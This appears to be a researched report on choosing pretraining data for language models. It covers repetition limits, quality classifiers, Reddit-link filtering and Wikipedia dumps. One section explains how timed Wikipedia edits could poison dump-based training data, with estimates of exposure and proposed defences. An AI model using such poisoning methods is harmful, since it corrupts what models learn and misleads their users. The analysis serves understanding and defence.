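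In 2023, Penedo and colleagues introduced RefinedWeb, a corpus made only of filtered and deduplicated web pages. Models trained on it matched models trained on curated mixtures. Their later web corpus, FineWeb, produced stronger models than RefinedWeb, as Zhou and colleagues note. These results suggest that developers can find good text on the open web if they filter it well, and so may not need text that someone else has already collected. But both corpora are highly selected, so the results don't suggest that an average web page is as useful as an average Wikipedia article.

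Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Aioli* that no existing method for automatically weighting groups of data consistently beat a baseline that samples evenly from each group.

### Repetition caps and larger models

Many developers now set a limit on repetition and let the search for a mixture work within it. In *Olmix*, the limit takes the form:

maximum weight = allowed passes × tokens in the source ÷ total training tokens

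If Wikipedia contains 10 billion tokens and developers train on it at most four times, it can make up at most 4% of a one-trillion-token run and about 0.7% of a six-trillion-token run. A small curated source therefore makes up a smaller share of the data as training runs grow, even if developers value it as much as before, unless the source grows too or developers accept more repetition.

The limit also affects how much weight other data gets. When Chen and colleagues loosened it step by step, the weight on web pages about software development rose and the weight on literature fell. Literature had received some of its share only because the model had run out of more useful pages on other topics. Some sources may have high weights in published mixtures for the same reason, rather than because they are especially valuable.

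Microsoft AI capped repetition at eight passes over each dataset to guard against overfitting and diminishing returns. By the 2023 formula, the eighth pass is worth about 65% of fresh text, so it is worthwhile if the repeated text is at least one and a half times as useful as the fresh text that would replace it. But the company has reasons to be more cautious than the formula implies. It says that very large models are unusually good at memorising and exhaust the new information in a repetitive corpus sooner than small models do.

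An experiment with an earlier generation of its models gives this some support. The company prepared two mixtures, one about half code and the other with much more science and mathematics. In small tests, the science-heavy mixture did better on held-out science text. The company then trained a model on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, using 23 billion parameters for each token. The science-heavy model led early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it on science about midway through training.

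When Microsoft AI looked for the cause, it found two high-quality science sources with many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture, or about 2.4 trillion training tokens, but only 0.3% of the other mixture. The company thinks these sources helped the smaller models, but that the larger ones had too little left to learn from them. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the company does not report a run with just those sources removed. The reversal itself is better supported, since the two runs differed only in their mixtures. It shows that a source can look valuable in the small experiments developers use to set weights and still be a poor choice for the final model.

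The company then tested its candidate mixtures at several scales. For MAI-Base-1, it trained the most promising ones with about 2.8 times the computing power of the main search, and the best candidate no longer changed with scale.

### From whole sources to single documents

All of this treats a source as one unit, although its documents can vary greatly in quality. A short Wikipedia entry on a minor railway station gets the same number of passes as a long article on thermodynamics. For the web data in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues instead repeat pages in the highest quality tiers within each topic and drop those in the lowest.

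In an invented example, a topic has 100 billion tokens, split into 20 equal tiers by document score. A developer who wants 100 billion training tokens from it could make one pass over everything, or make five passes over the top two tiers and one pass over the next ten, and drop the remaining eight. The topic's sampling weight and its average of one pass are the same in both cases, but in the second, some documents appear five times and others never appear. An author who wants to know how often such a corpus repeats their document would therefore learn more from the document's score than from the averages in published mixtures.

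There is decent evidence that repeating selected documents can beat adding fresh ones. In 2023, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, in *D4*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of web text. One model made a single pass over 40 billion tokens. The others made two passes over 20 billion, chosen either at random or by the D4 method. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text (lower is better):

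| Training text | Perplexity, sources other than web crawls | Perplexity, instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion tokens, one pass | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| 20 billion random tokens, two passes | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| 20 billion selected tokens, two passes | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Repeating randomly chosen pages did slight harm, but repeating pages selected by D4 helped because they were more varied. D4 compares the pages' embeddings, removes pages that are nearly the same in meaning, and then discards the most typical of those that remain. It does not look for text that resembles Wikipedia or any other curated source.

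Developers can also choose which text to repeat by its resemblance to a curated source. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of their web text that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict most easily. They trained on it for almost two passes and found that this selection improved results on language tasks. In both experiments, the repeated text came entirely from the web.

But developers can be too selective. In one experiment, Sedova and colleagues scored web pages with a quality classifier and compared the top 1% with broader selections. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so giving it even a tenth of a 30-billion-token run would mean repeating it about 115 times. By the end of a run that long, the best loss was 2.33 with the top 10% of pages and 2.80 with the top 1%. The top 5% did best in runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10% did better in longer runs.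 The longer the run, the more it helped to include slightly lower-scoring pages to get more text.

A larger training budget does not necessarily mean more repetitions of the highest-scoring pages. It may instead add pages that score well but not exceptionally, which a smaller run would have left out.

### Saving the best text for mid-training

Developers can also choose when to use curated text. One reason to use it in mid-training, a short final phase, is that small, valuable sources can make up a large share of the data without much repetition. Giving 10 billion tokens of Wikipedia a 10% weight throughout a six-trillion-token run would take 60 passes over the text, while the same weight in a 100-billion-token mid-training phase takes one.

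Dolmino, the mid-training mixture for *Olmo 3*, is selective, but much of it is high-scoring web pages and synthetic text rather than the best-known curated sources.

Microsoft AI, by contrast, added no new or synthetic sources in this phase. It gave science and mathematics more weight, taken almost entirely from general text, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. To set the weights within each category, the company used microanneals, short trial runs that test one source at a time.

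It also filtered some of the sources again. Among scientific documents, mostly PDFs, it kept those with high technical correctness and at least a moderate depth of reasoning, which favoured documents that analyse a problem and dropped those that mainly state facts. In code, it kept web files such as HTML and CSS from its highest-rated repositories but removed them from lower-rated ones, where they were mostly standalone pages of poor quality. A document repeated several times in pretraining could therefore be absent from mid-training.

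Microsoft AI then set stricter limits on sources the model already seemed to have memorised. To identify them, it compared two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining). It measured how much the model's predictions had improved on held-out text from each source, and what fraction of that improvement came from tokens the later checkpoint predicted with a probability above 99%. If the fraction was high, the model was probably reproducing passages it had seen or exploiting a repetitive format, so the company allowed fewer further passes over that source than over sources with a low fraction.

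This rule fits the finding by Sedova and colleagues that overfitting depends on the number of passes. If the same holds across training phases, a source that a developer has already repeated many times in pretraining can be repeated fewer times in mid-training before the model overfits. A source the model has seen less often could be the better choice even if its quality is slightly lower.

There is less evidence for saving text until the end of training than there is on repetition. The experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, *Repetition Mismatch* and the Apple study all kept the mixture constant throughout each run, so they cannot show whether five passes at the end help more than five passes spread over the whole run. Very high shares of curated text did work best in the short runs in *Repetition Mismatch*, but those models were trained from scratch, whereas a model entering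 mid-training has already learned from trillions of tokens.

Placing a document late in training does not guarantee that each exposure has more effect. The learning rate controls how far a model changes in response to each batch of text, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. In the first mid-training stage of MAI-Base-1, the learning rate started at a tenth of its pretraining peak and fell further. Less text came after a document in that stage that could displace what the model had learned from it, but the model also learned from it in smaller steps.

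## The Reddit-karma link filter and the filters that followed it

OpenAI used votes from Reddit users to pick out the better web pages for training GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019. Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, where users post links or text and other users vote the posts up or down. A post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. OpenAI downloaded the web pages linked from posts with at least three karma and trained on those pages, not on the posts themselves.

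### How OpenAI built WebText

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues named the resulting corpus WebText and explained why they had not simply used Common Crawl, which was easily large enough but contained many unintelligible pages. An earlier team had dealt with this by keeping only the pages most similar to the test it wanted a model to pass, but Radford and colleagues did not want to choose the tasks in advance. Paying people to sort a whole crawl would have cost too much, so they relied on sorting that Reddit users had already done for free. They treated three karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

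The rule produced 45 million links. The version of WebText used to train GPT-2 left out links posted after December 2017. After deduplication and cleaning, it held slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Dead pages, repeated links and pages with little text probably explain much of the drop from links to documents, though Radford and colleagues give no breakdown. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made GPT-2's results harder to interpret.

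GPT-2 was trained only on WebText and beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling benchmarks without training on them. But Radford and colleagues do not report a matching model trained on unfiltered web pages, so it is hard to say how much the karma rule contributed to these results.

According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI's WebText2 extended the corpus with links from January to October 2018 under the same rule and reached 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens. OpenAI used this version for GPT-3.

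OpenAI never released WebText, but other researchers rebuilt it from the published description. The first copy, OpenWebText (2019), also has about 8 million documents. A larger one, EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020, and Gao and colleagues included it in the Pile. The copies contain the same kind of page as WebText, but the specific pages often differ. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of harmful text in language models and their training data, found an overlap of only about 29% between WebText and OpenWebText. Much of the difference is probably because the two corpora cover different periods and were cleaned differently.

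### What three karma measures

A link met the rule if a few more people voted for its post than against it. They may have voted because of the headline, without opening the link. Even if they read the page, its contents could have changed before OpenAI downloaded it, which was probably years later in some cases. A link with three karma also counted as much as one with thirty thousand.

Three karma is a low threshold, though apparently no one has published a measurement of how easily links reach it. Reddit counts the poster's own upvote by default, so a link needs only two more net upvotes. The threshold was the same in a subreddit with a few dozen members as in one with millions, and a very small group could meet it. But when people posted the links in WebText, they had no reason to think that votes might affect a language model. Any later corpus built with the same rule would lack that protection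 against vote manipulation, because OpenAI had published the threshold.

The votes also come from an unusual group of people. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites survey figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. The users who post links and vote on them may be even less typical.

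Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. British and American news organisations topped the list, starting with the BBC and the *Guardian* at about 1.5% each. The ten largest domains together supplied only about 11% of the documents, but a page on an established news site had a far better chance of getting in than a page on an obscure one, because Reddit users post so many links to the news.

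Popularity on Reddit is a weak guide to accuracy. *RealToxicityPrompts* traced at least 272,000 of the documents shared by WebText and OpenWebText, or about 12%, to news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability. Most news links on Reddit do lead to reliable sites. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) counted 7.5 million links to a set of reliable news sites and 634,000 to a set of unreliable ones. But it counted links regardless of karma, so a mostly reliable corpus may owe more to what users post than to how they vote.

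The rule also treated three votes the same in every subreddit, although they mean different things in different communities. OpenAI excluded some sexually explicit and offensive subreddits, but at least 63,000 documents in the overlap came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or put behind a warning. About 40,000 documents in GPT-2's training data had been shared on one of them, r/The_Donald. Some of these were probably ordinary news articles that members wanted to discuss or mock, so these counts do not measure how much extremist writing the corpus held.

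One defence of the rule is that OpenAI only needed pages better than a random sample of Common Crawl, an easy standard to beat. OpenWebText2 also kept most of its weight in the later DoReMi mixture, which is some evidence that linked pages are useful.

### Being in a source, linked from it or similar to it

A text can benefit from a curated source in three ways. It can be part of the source, like a Wikipedia article. The source can link to it, as Reddit posts linked to the pages in WebText. Or it can resemble text that developers took from the source, so a quality classifier may score it highly even if nobody connected with the source has seen it.

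The benefit of being linked on Reddit, resembling the linked pages, or posting on Reddit depends on the model. GPT-3's training made 2.9 passes over WebText2 but only 0.44 over the filtered Common Crawl, whose filter favored pages that resembled WebText. Reddit posts were not a separate source in the mixture, so for GPT-3, having a page linked on Reddit was more useful than posting there.

Meta used links differently for its LLaMA models, as training data for a classifier. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained the classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references from randomly chosen pages, then discarded every Common Crawl page that it did not classify as a reference. Training the largest models took 2.45 passes over Wikipedia articles and 1.10 over the remaining Common Crawl pages. A page got no extra passes for being cited by Wikipedia. A cited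 page would probably have been kept, but so would a similar uncited page.

Many cited pages may not have been among the classifier's examples. *RedPajama* (2024), which describes an attempt to rebuild LLaMA's corpus, reports extracting 38 million links from Wikipedia and downloading only 300,000 of the pages. A page could also get into LLaMA's training data without looking like a reference, because another 15% of the mixture came from C4, a web corpus filtered mostly by simple rules about punctuation and length.

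### From link lists to classifiers

Developers moved from using linked pages as training text to using them as examples for a classifier, probably mainly because a list of links supplies too little text for a large training run. Four passes over the 22.9 billion tokens in WebText2 would provide about 92 billion training tokens, or 0.3% of a 30-trillion-token run like the one behind MAI-Base-1. A classifier can learn from a small set of examples and then score any number of pages.

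The table compares five such classifiers. DCLM (DataComp-LM) is a 2024 project for testing ways to filter Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is a web corpus from the same year, filtered for educational pages.

| Classifier | Examples of good text | Who or what selected the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | WebText, Wikipedia and books | Reddit voters, Wikipedia editors and the compilers of the book collection |
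| The Pile's Common Crawl filter (2020) | OpenWebText2 | Reddit voters |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages cited by Wikipedia | Wikipedia editors |
| DCLM (2024) | Highly rated Reddit explanations and synthetic instructions with answers | Reddit voters and the makers of the synthetic dataset |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Web pages with high educational ratings | A language model |

OpenAI set the strictness of GPT-3's classifier so that the pages it kept would have scores matching those of WebText. Reddit votes therefore influenced GPT-3's Common Crawl text as well as WebText2.

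Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher on average. With other factors held constant, an entirely urban county would score about 7 percentage points above an entirely rural one, and doubling local home values would add about one point. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

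But OpenAI's selection rule magnified small differences in score. Under GPT-3's filter formula, a score increase of 0.01 raises a page's chance of being kept by a relative 5% to 9%, depending on its starting score. Going from 0.43 to 0.50 raises that chance from 1.7% to 2.6%, or by about half. This assumes that the rebuilt classifier scores pages on the same scale as OpenAI's, which nobody outside the company can check.

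Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronoun use. Such an increase, for example from 0.30 to 0.65, would make a page about eight times as likely to pass the filter.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other standards of quality. They found no significant difference in scores between articles from news outlets rated high and low for factual accuracy. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama tended to score below fan fiction.

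These results are a good reason not to read the scores as a measure of merit, but they are weaker evidence of how well the filter removes junk, because all the texts tested were real prose by people, while much of Common Crawl is boilerplate, advertising and broken text. In the researchers' own test, the rebuilt classifier separated the reference text from ordinary web text with 92% accuracy. A filter can be good at removing junk and still be unfair or arbitrary in choosing among the remaining pages. Stricter filtering makes this problem worse, because there is less junk left to remove. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Gao in which aggressive use of GPT-3's filter worsened results on downstream tasks.

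### DCLM and the change of reference set

DCLM's classifier also depends on Reddit votes, but for answers rather than links. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), some of its positive examples are questions from the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations, paired with their highest-scoring answers. The rest come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses. The negative examples are random web pages. People who vote on an answer at least have the text in front of them, which is not always true of people who vote on a link.

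Changing a classifier's examples of good text can reverse which pages it favors. News sites were the most common sources in OpenWebText, so a news article was a typical example of good text for GPT-3's classifier. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a classifier trained the same way as DCLM's gave almost no chance of being high quality. Many were well-written and informative, and the paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. Because this finding comes from extreme cases, it does not show how often good news articles fail the filter.

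Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, would give each page the score:

score = frequency in reference set ÷ (frequency in reference set + frequency on the web)

Suppose news reports and simple explanations of science each make up 5% of the reference set. If news reports make up 10% of the web, they score 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 0.33. If the explanations make up only 0.5% of the web, they score 5 ÷ (5 + 0.5), or 0.91. Both types are equally common in the reference set, but the explanations score much higher because they are rarer on the web. A page therefore scores high only if it resembles the reference set in ways that most web pages do not.

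Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on models with 350 million parameters, using several reference sets, including the combination that DCLM uses. As they filtered the web text more strictly, the models generally got better at answering school science questions. But with most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference text only up to a point, then got worse. If the filter worked by making the training data more like the reference set, they should have kept getting better.

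Their explanation is that the filter favours only the part of the reference set least like ordinary web text, which is also the part closest to the test questions. They found that training on the filtered web pages sometimes gave better results than training on the reference set, although the reference set was large enough to train on. An author could sometimes gain more from writing text similar to a curated source than from being in it, if the developer uses the source only as a set of examples.

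### Ratings by language models

Some newer filters don't use a curated reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model trained on those ratings scored the rest. In principle, this should remove the advantage of looking like Wikipedia.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that classifiers meant to score the educational value of web pages give higher scores to pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia-style articles, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with three such classifiers. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers, both from NVIDIA, had larger increases. At a cut-off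 of 3, between 5% and 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, failed in their original form but passed after rewriting. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

The original ratings seem to be part of the problem. When people rated 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for typical pages may be smaller. Some rewritten pages may also really have been better training text, because they were clearer or less cluttered. The researchers did not train a model on them to find out.

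One response is to combine classifiers that have different biases. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) did this mainly to keep more text, since FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard about 90% of their data. With combined classifiers, whether a page is kept depends less on any one reference set, but combining them cannot correct a bias they all share. The two NVIDIA classifiers that favoured Wikipedia's style come from the same project.

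### Whether developers still use Reddit links

The most recent corpus known to contain pages selected by Reddit links is one that Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA described in July 2024. It included 14 billion tokens from OpenWebText2, compared with 284 billion from its largest Common Crawl snapshot. No corpus from 2025 or 2026 is known to use a Reddit-link filter, but this is weak evidence that developers have stopped using the method, because there are many recent corpora and most commercial developers do not describe theirs in enough detail to tell.

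Reddit votes still have an indirect effect through DCLM's examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus filtered with DCLM's classifier and a second one trained on synthetic text and pages rated by a language model. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a small model for phones and other devices, describes a classifier whose training examples include the same Reddit explanations. In both cases, votes on a few hundred thousand old answers affect which new web pages are included, whether or not anyone has posted those pages on Reddit.

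Microsoft AI still uses links on social platforms to help find sites for its long-form collection, but it does not say which platforms it uses or whether votes matter. For a page published now, a popular Reddit post probably helps more by leading crawlers to the page than by getting it through a quality filter.

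## Wikipedia as training text

Almost every training mixture whose contents are public, with the exception of GPT-2's, includes Wikipedia's own articles as well as any web pages that a filter keeps for resembling them. Wikipedia made up most of the training text for some older models. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, and that a multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. In recent mixtures, Wikipedia's share is usually a few per cent or less, though developers tend to repeat it more than web text.

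Apart from its quality, developers have practical reasons to use Wikipedia. It covers a huge range of subjects in a consistent format, and anyone can download all of it. Its licence also lets anyone reuse the text if they give credit. Some of Wikipedia's supporters argue that AI companies break that condition when their models use the text without naming the source.

### From article to training file

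The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, regularly publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. According to Carlini and colleagues, Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers work from a dump. AI companies still send the site many automated requests. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales complained in June 2026 that serving millions of these requests costs real money (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). Wales also said that several technology giants had signed agreements with Wikipedia. The foundation offers paid interfaces, partly to recover some of these costs.

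For each article, developers normally use the single version that was live when the dump was made. If someone adds a paragraph in January and another editor cuts it in March, an April dump won't contain it. Corrections made after the dump are also missing. The copy of Wikipedia in *Olmo 3* was more than two years old when the model appeared, so it still contained mistakes that editors had since fixed.

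Articles in a Wikipedia dump are in wikitext, the markup that editors type. Most developers convert it to plain prose, but Microsoft AI got better results from the raw markup. It says that tools for processing wikitext are less mature than those for HTML, and it accepts the extra length because Wikipedia is valuable and small. If the cleaned text is about 10 billion tokens, as in *Olmix*, the markup would be about 30 billion, and one pass over it would be only 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token run.

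Raw markup also keeps the footnotes, which plain-text conversions tend to drop. Footnotes usually give the title and web address of each cited page, so a model trained on the markup can learn which sources an article cites, but it isn't trained on the text of those sources unless they are elsewhere in the corpus.

### What survives editing

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but keeping a sentence in an article is harder than adding it. According to the Australian technology news site Information Age, the main content rules require articles to be objective, to be based on reliable third-party sources that readers can check, and to contain no original research. A subject must also be notable, which generally means independent sources have already covered it in some depth. The conflict-of-interest rules strongly discourage people from writing about themselves, their employers or their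 clients, and paid editors must disclose who is paying them.

Volunteers enforce most of Wikipedia's rules after publication. They can undo an edit, rewrite it or nominate the whole article for deletion, which usually starts a discussion lasting about a week. Programs help with the most obvious damage. One of them, ClueBot NG, has used machine learning to find vandalism since 2010.

Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of English Wikipedia's edit history, ending in June 2022, to estimate how quickly editors reverse changes. They identified reversals by the comments editors typically leave when undoing a change. About half of the reversals came within five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour and one in ten took more than a day.

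These figures only cover edits that somebody eventually undid, so they don't show how many bad edits last for months. They are probably more accurate for crude vandalism than for slightly promotional sentences with plausible footnotes. Carlini and colleagues also assumed that each reversal undid the edit just before it, so when the damage was older, the response looks faster than it was.

Text that follows every rule can also disappear, because another editor may shorten it, merge it into a different article or replace it with a better explanation. Unlike a book, which stays more or less as its author wrote it, a Wikipedia passage has to remain acceptable to other editors until a developer downloads a copy, and until each later dump that developers use is made.

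### The rules on AI-generated text

English Wikipedia now prohibits editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Volunteers adopted the rule on 20 March 2026, after months of argument and a growing number of AI-related complaints that had overwhelmed editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The vote was 40 to 2. The stated reason is that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies".

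The previous guideline was much narrower. Under its November 2025 wording, which Willison (2025) quotes, editors were not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the guideline did not cover additions to existing articles and that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the new rule's two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition if they know both languages well enough to check the result.

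Enforcement is difficult because some people naturally write like a language model. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors are not supposed to reject text for its style alone but to check whether it follows the content policies. Since August 2025, they have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, without the usual week of discussion. In September 2026, English Wikipedia turned on a warning that appears when someone pastes text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot.

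The ban was still in force in October 2026, when International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) described efforts to preserve a human-written core. Some other editions have similar rules. German Wikipedia's editors approved a broad ban in February 2026 with almost two-thirds of the vote, and Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted one similar to the English rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

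If the ban works, Wikipedia will become more useful to developers like Microsoft AI, which tries to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining. Wikipedia already contained some AI-generated text before the ban. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran detectors on recently created pages, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. The detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. That share is noticeable, but new articles are a very small part of a Wikipedia dump.

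### Edits that get caught in a dump

A harmful edit can end up in training data even if editors remove it quickly. If the dump copies the article before they act, that version stays in the dump permanently, and a developer who makes several passes over Wikipedia will train the model on the edit each time. This would rarely happen by chance, but Carlini and colleagues found that the timing of the dumps was predictable enough for someone to do it on purpose.

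They estimated that, for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, a malicious edit could get into the dump before anyone removed it. They calculated this without editing any articles, by combining the reversal times above with estimates of when past dumps had copied each article.

Some of their assumptions make the figure too high. They ignored Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, and they chose the best timing with hindsight. Other assumptions make it too low. They allowed only one attempt per article and used cautious estimates of when each article was copied. They also had to assume that editors would find a deliberate manipulation as quickly as they find other edits they undo.

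The 6.5% is better understood as a rough average chance of success for a single edit than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could realistically corrupt. To get that much altered text into one dump, an attacker would have to edit every article, and English Wikipedia has millions. Carlini and colleagues agree that blocks and rate limits would probably prevent editing on that scale.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" does not test a language model trained on an altered Wikipedia dump. It estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia and argues that this is far more than earlier attacks needed. But its own experiments used image models. The paper therefore gives good evidence that a short-lived edit can get into the training data, but much less evidence of how that edit would affect a model that also trains on trillions of other tokens.

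The same analysis of 35 other language editions gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one. Smaller editions often had more predictable dumps. Carlini and colleagues add that multilingual corpora tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English corpora do, which makes the problem worse for languages other than English.

They proposed two defences:

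- **Copy the articles in random order over a longer period.** Nobody could then tell when the dump would reach a given article. With a random order spread over 24 hours, they estimate that about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit of this kind.
- **Hold each dump back before releasing it.** Trusted editors' corrections from the waiting period would go into the final version. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many.

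The first estimate is probably a little optimistic. It uses an average reversal time of 2.5 hours, but if one reversal in ten takes more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average. Neither defence would help much against a subtle change that editors don't notice.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues report that the maintainers of six image datasets adopted a different defence, which checks that downloaded files still match the originals, but the paper reports no change to Wikipedia's dumps. Even without one, developers could compare two dumps made weeks apart and use only the text that appears in both. This would remove most short-lived edits, though the articles would be slightly older.

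### Propaganda and AI-generated news in the footnotes

The best-documented cases of unreliable material reaching Wikipedia involve its citations. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted Wikipedia's links to the Pravda network, a group of several hundred sites that republish pro-Kremlin material. They found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Russian Wikipedia had 922 of them and Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, together 79% of the total. English Wikipedia had 133, about one for every 50,000 articles.

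DFRLab treats the pattern as strategic, citing bursts of activity and similar biographies in several languages, but it doesn't identify who added the links. Most of them led to the network's earliest outlet, a Crimean news site, and many of the Russian articles were biographies or accounts of regional politics. Ordinary editors looking for a source on a local event could have added many of these links. In Ukrainian Wikipedia, the articles with such links included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to want to promote. Although the count is good evidence that the sites got into Wikipedia's footnotes, it is weak evidence of how much propaganda got into its articles.

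It is also weak evidence of an effect on training. DFRLab found Pravda material in chatbots' answers, but a chatbot can get that from a web search without having trained on it. Some studies found that leading models repeated the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, while ISD, which also studies online disinformation, found that popular models rarely cite Pravda links.

DFRLab doesn't report what editors did about the links, but an earlier count of articles citing four other pro-Kremlin outlets gives some indication of how much the response can differ between editions. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* found the most such articles in Russian Wikipedia (136), followed by Arabic (70), Spanish (52), Portuguese (45) and Vietnamese (32). The English and French editions once had many too, which suggests that their editors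 had since removed most of them.

Editors can also block links to a site. Under Wikipedia's spam blacklist guideline, the software rejects any edit that adds a link to a listed address. Existing links stay until someone removes them.

Sites that may not be trying to influence Wikipedia have caused a larger problem. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites with large amounts of AI-generated text. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). That is about sixteen times the number of Pravda links found in all 44 editions. Editors probably added many of these references in good faith, since the sites look like ordinary news outlets.

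In November 2026, Next and Wikimédia France, a French association that supports Wikipedia, announced a joint response that includes a moderation tool. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) presents the tool. Volunteers are spending December removing references to 31 of the sites, one for each day of the month. Finishing would cover only 1.4% of the sites found, but blocking new links could stop the total from growing.

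A site cited in a Wikipedia article has much less influence on the training text than the article's editors do, because the cited page doesn't become part of Wikipedia. If the developer strips the markup, the footnote normally disappears, leaving only the sentence an editor wrote from the cited page. That sentence can still be false, and nothing in the plain text shows the model that it came from a bad source.

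### Wikipedia as a place for one author's text

Wikipedia is arguably the best place to publish something for future models to learn. Almost every developer whose training data is documented uses it, often for several passes, whereas a licensed archive only reaches models whose developers have bought access. Models can also see rewritten versions of the text during mid-training.

Wikipedia does not allow most of what people want to publish. An essay that argues for a new idea is original research, and an author who adds their own essay also has a conflict of interest. If a newspaper or journal later discusses the essay, an editor might add a sentence or two about it, in neutral language and perhaps next to a critic's reply.

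Suppose the essay is 2,000 tokens long and its summary in Wikipedia is 60. At GPT-3's rates (0.44 passes for web text and 3.4 for Wikipedia), an essay on a web page that was certain to pass the quality filter would supply an average of 880 training tokens (2,000 × 0.44), and the summary would supply 204 (60 × 3.4). The summary would appear in training nearly eight times as often, but it would contain much less of the argument, and in someone else's words. If the web page had a quality score of 0.5, the essay would supply only about 22 tokens on average, fewer than the summary. The author also can't choose between them, because the essay has to be published and noticed elsewhere before Wikipedia can summarize it.

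Wikipedia is much better suited to facts that reliable sources have already reported. Someone who adds a well-sourced explanation of a chemical process or a history of a small town can choose most of the wording, and other editors have little reason to remove it. The contribution probably matters most on obscure subjects, where the article may make up a large part of the training text on the topic. On popular or disputed subjects, more editors watch the article, and the corpus usually contains far more text from comment pages and other websites than from Wikipedia.

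## Reddit and Stack Exchange posts as training text

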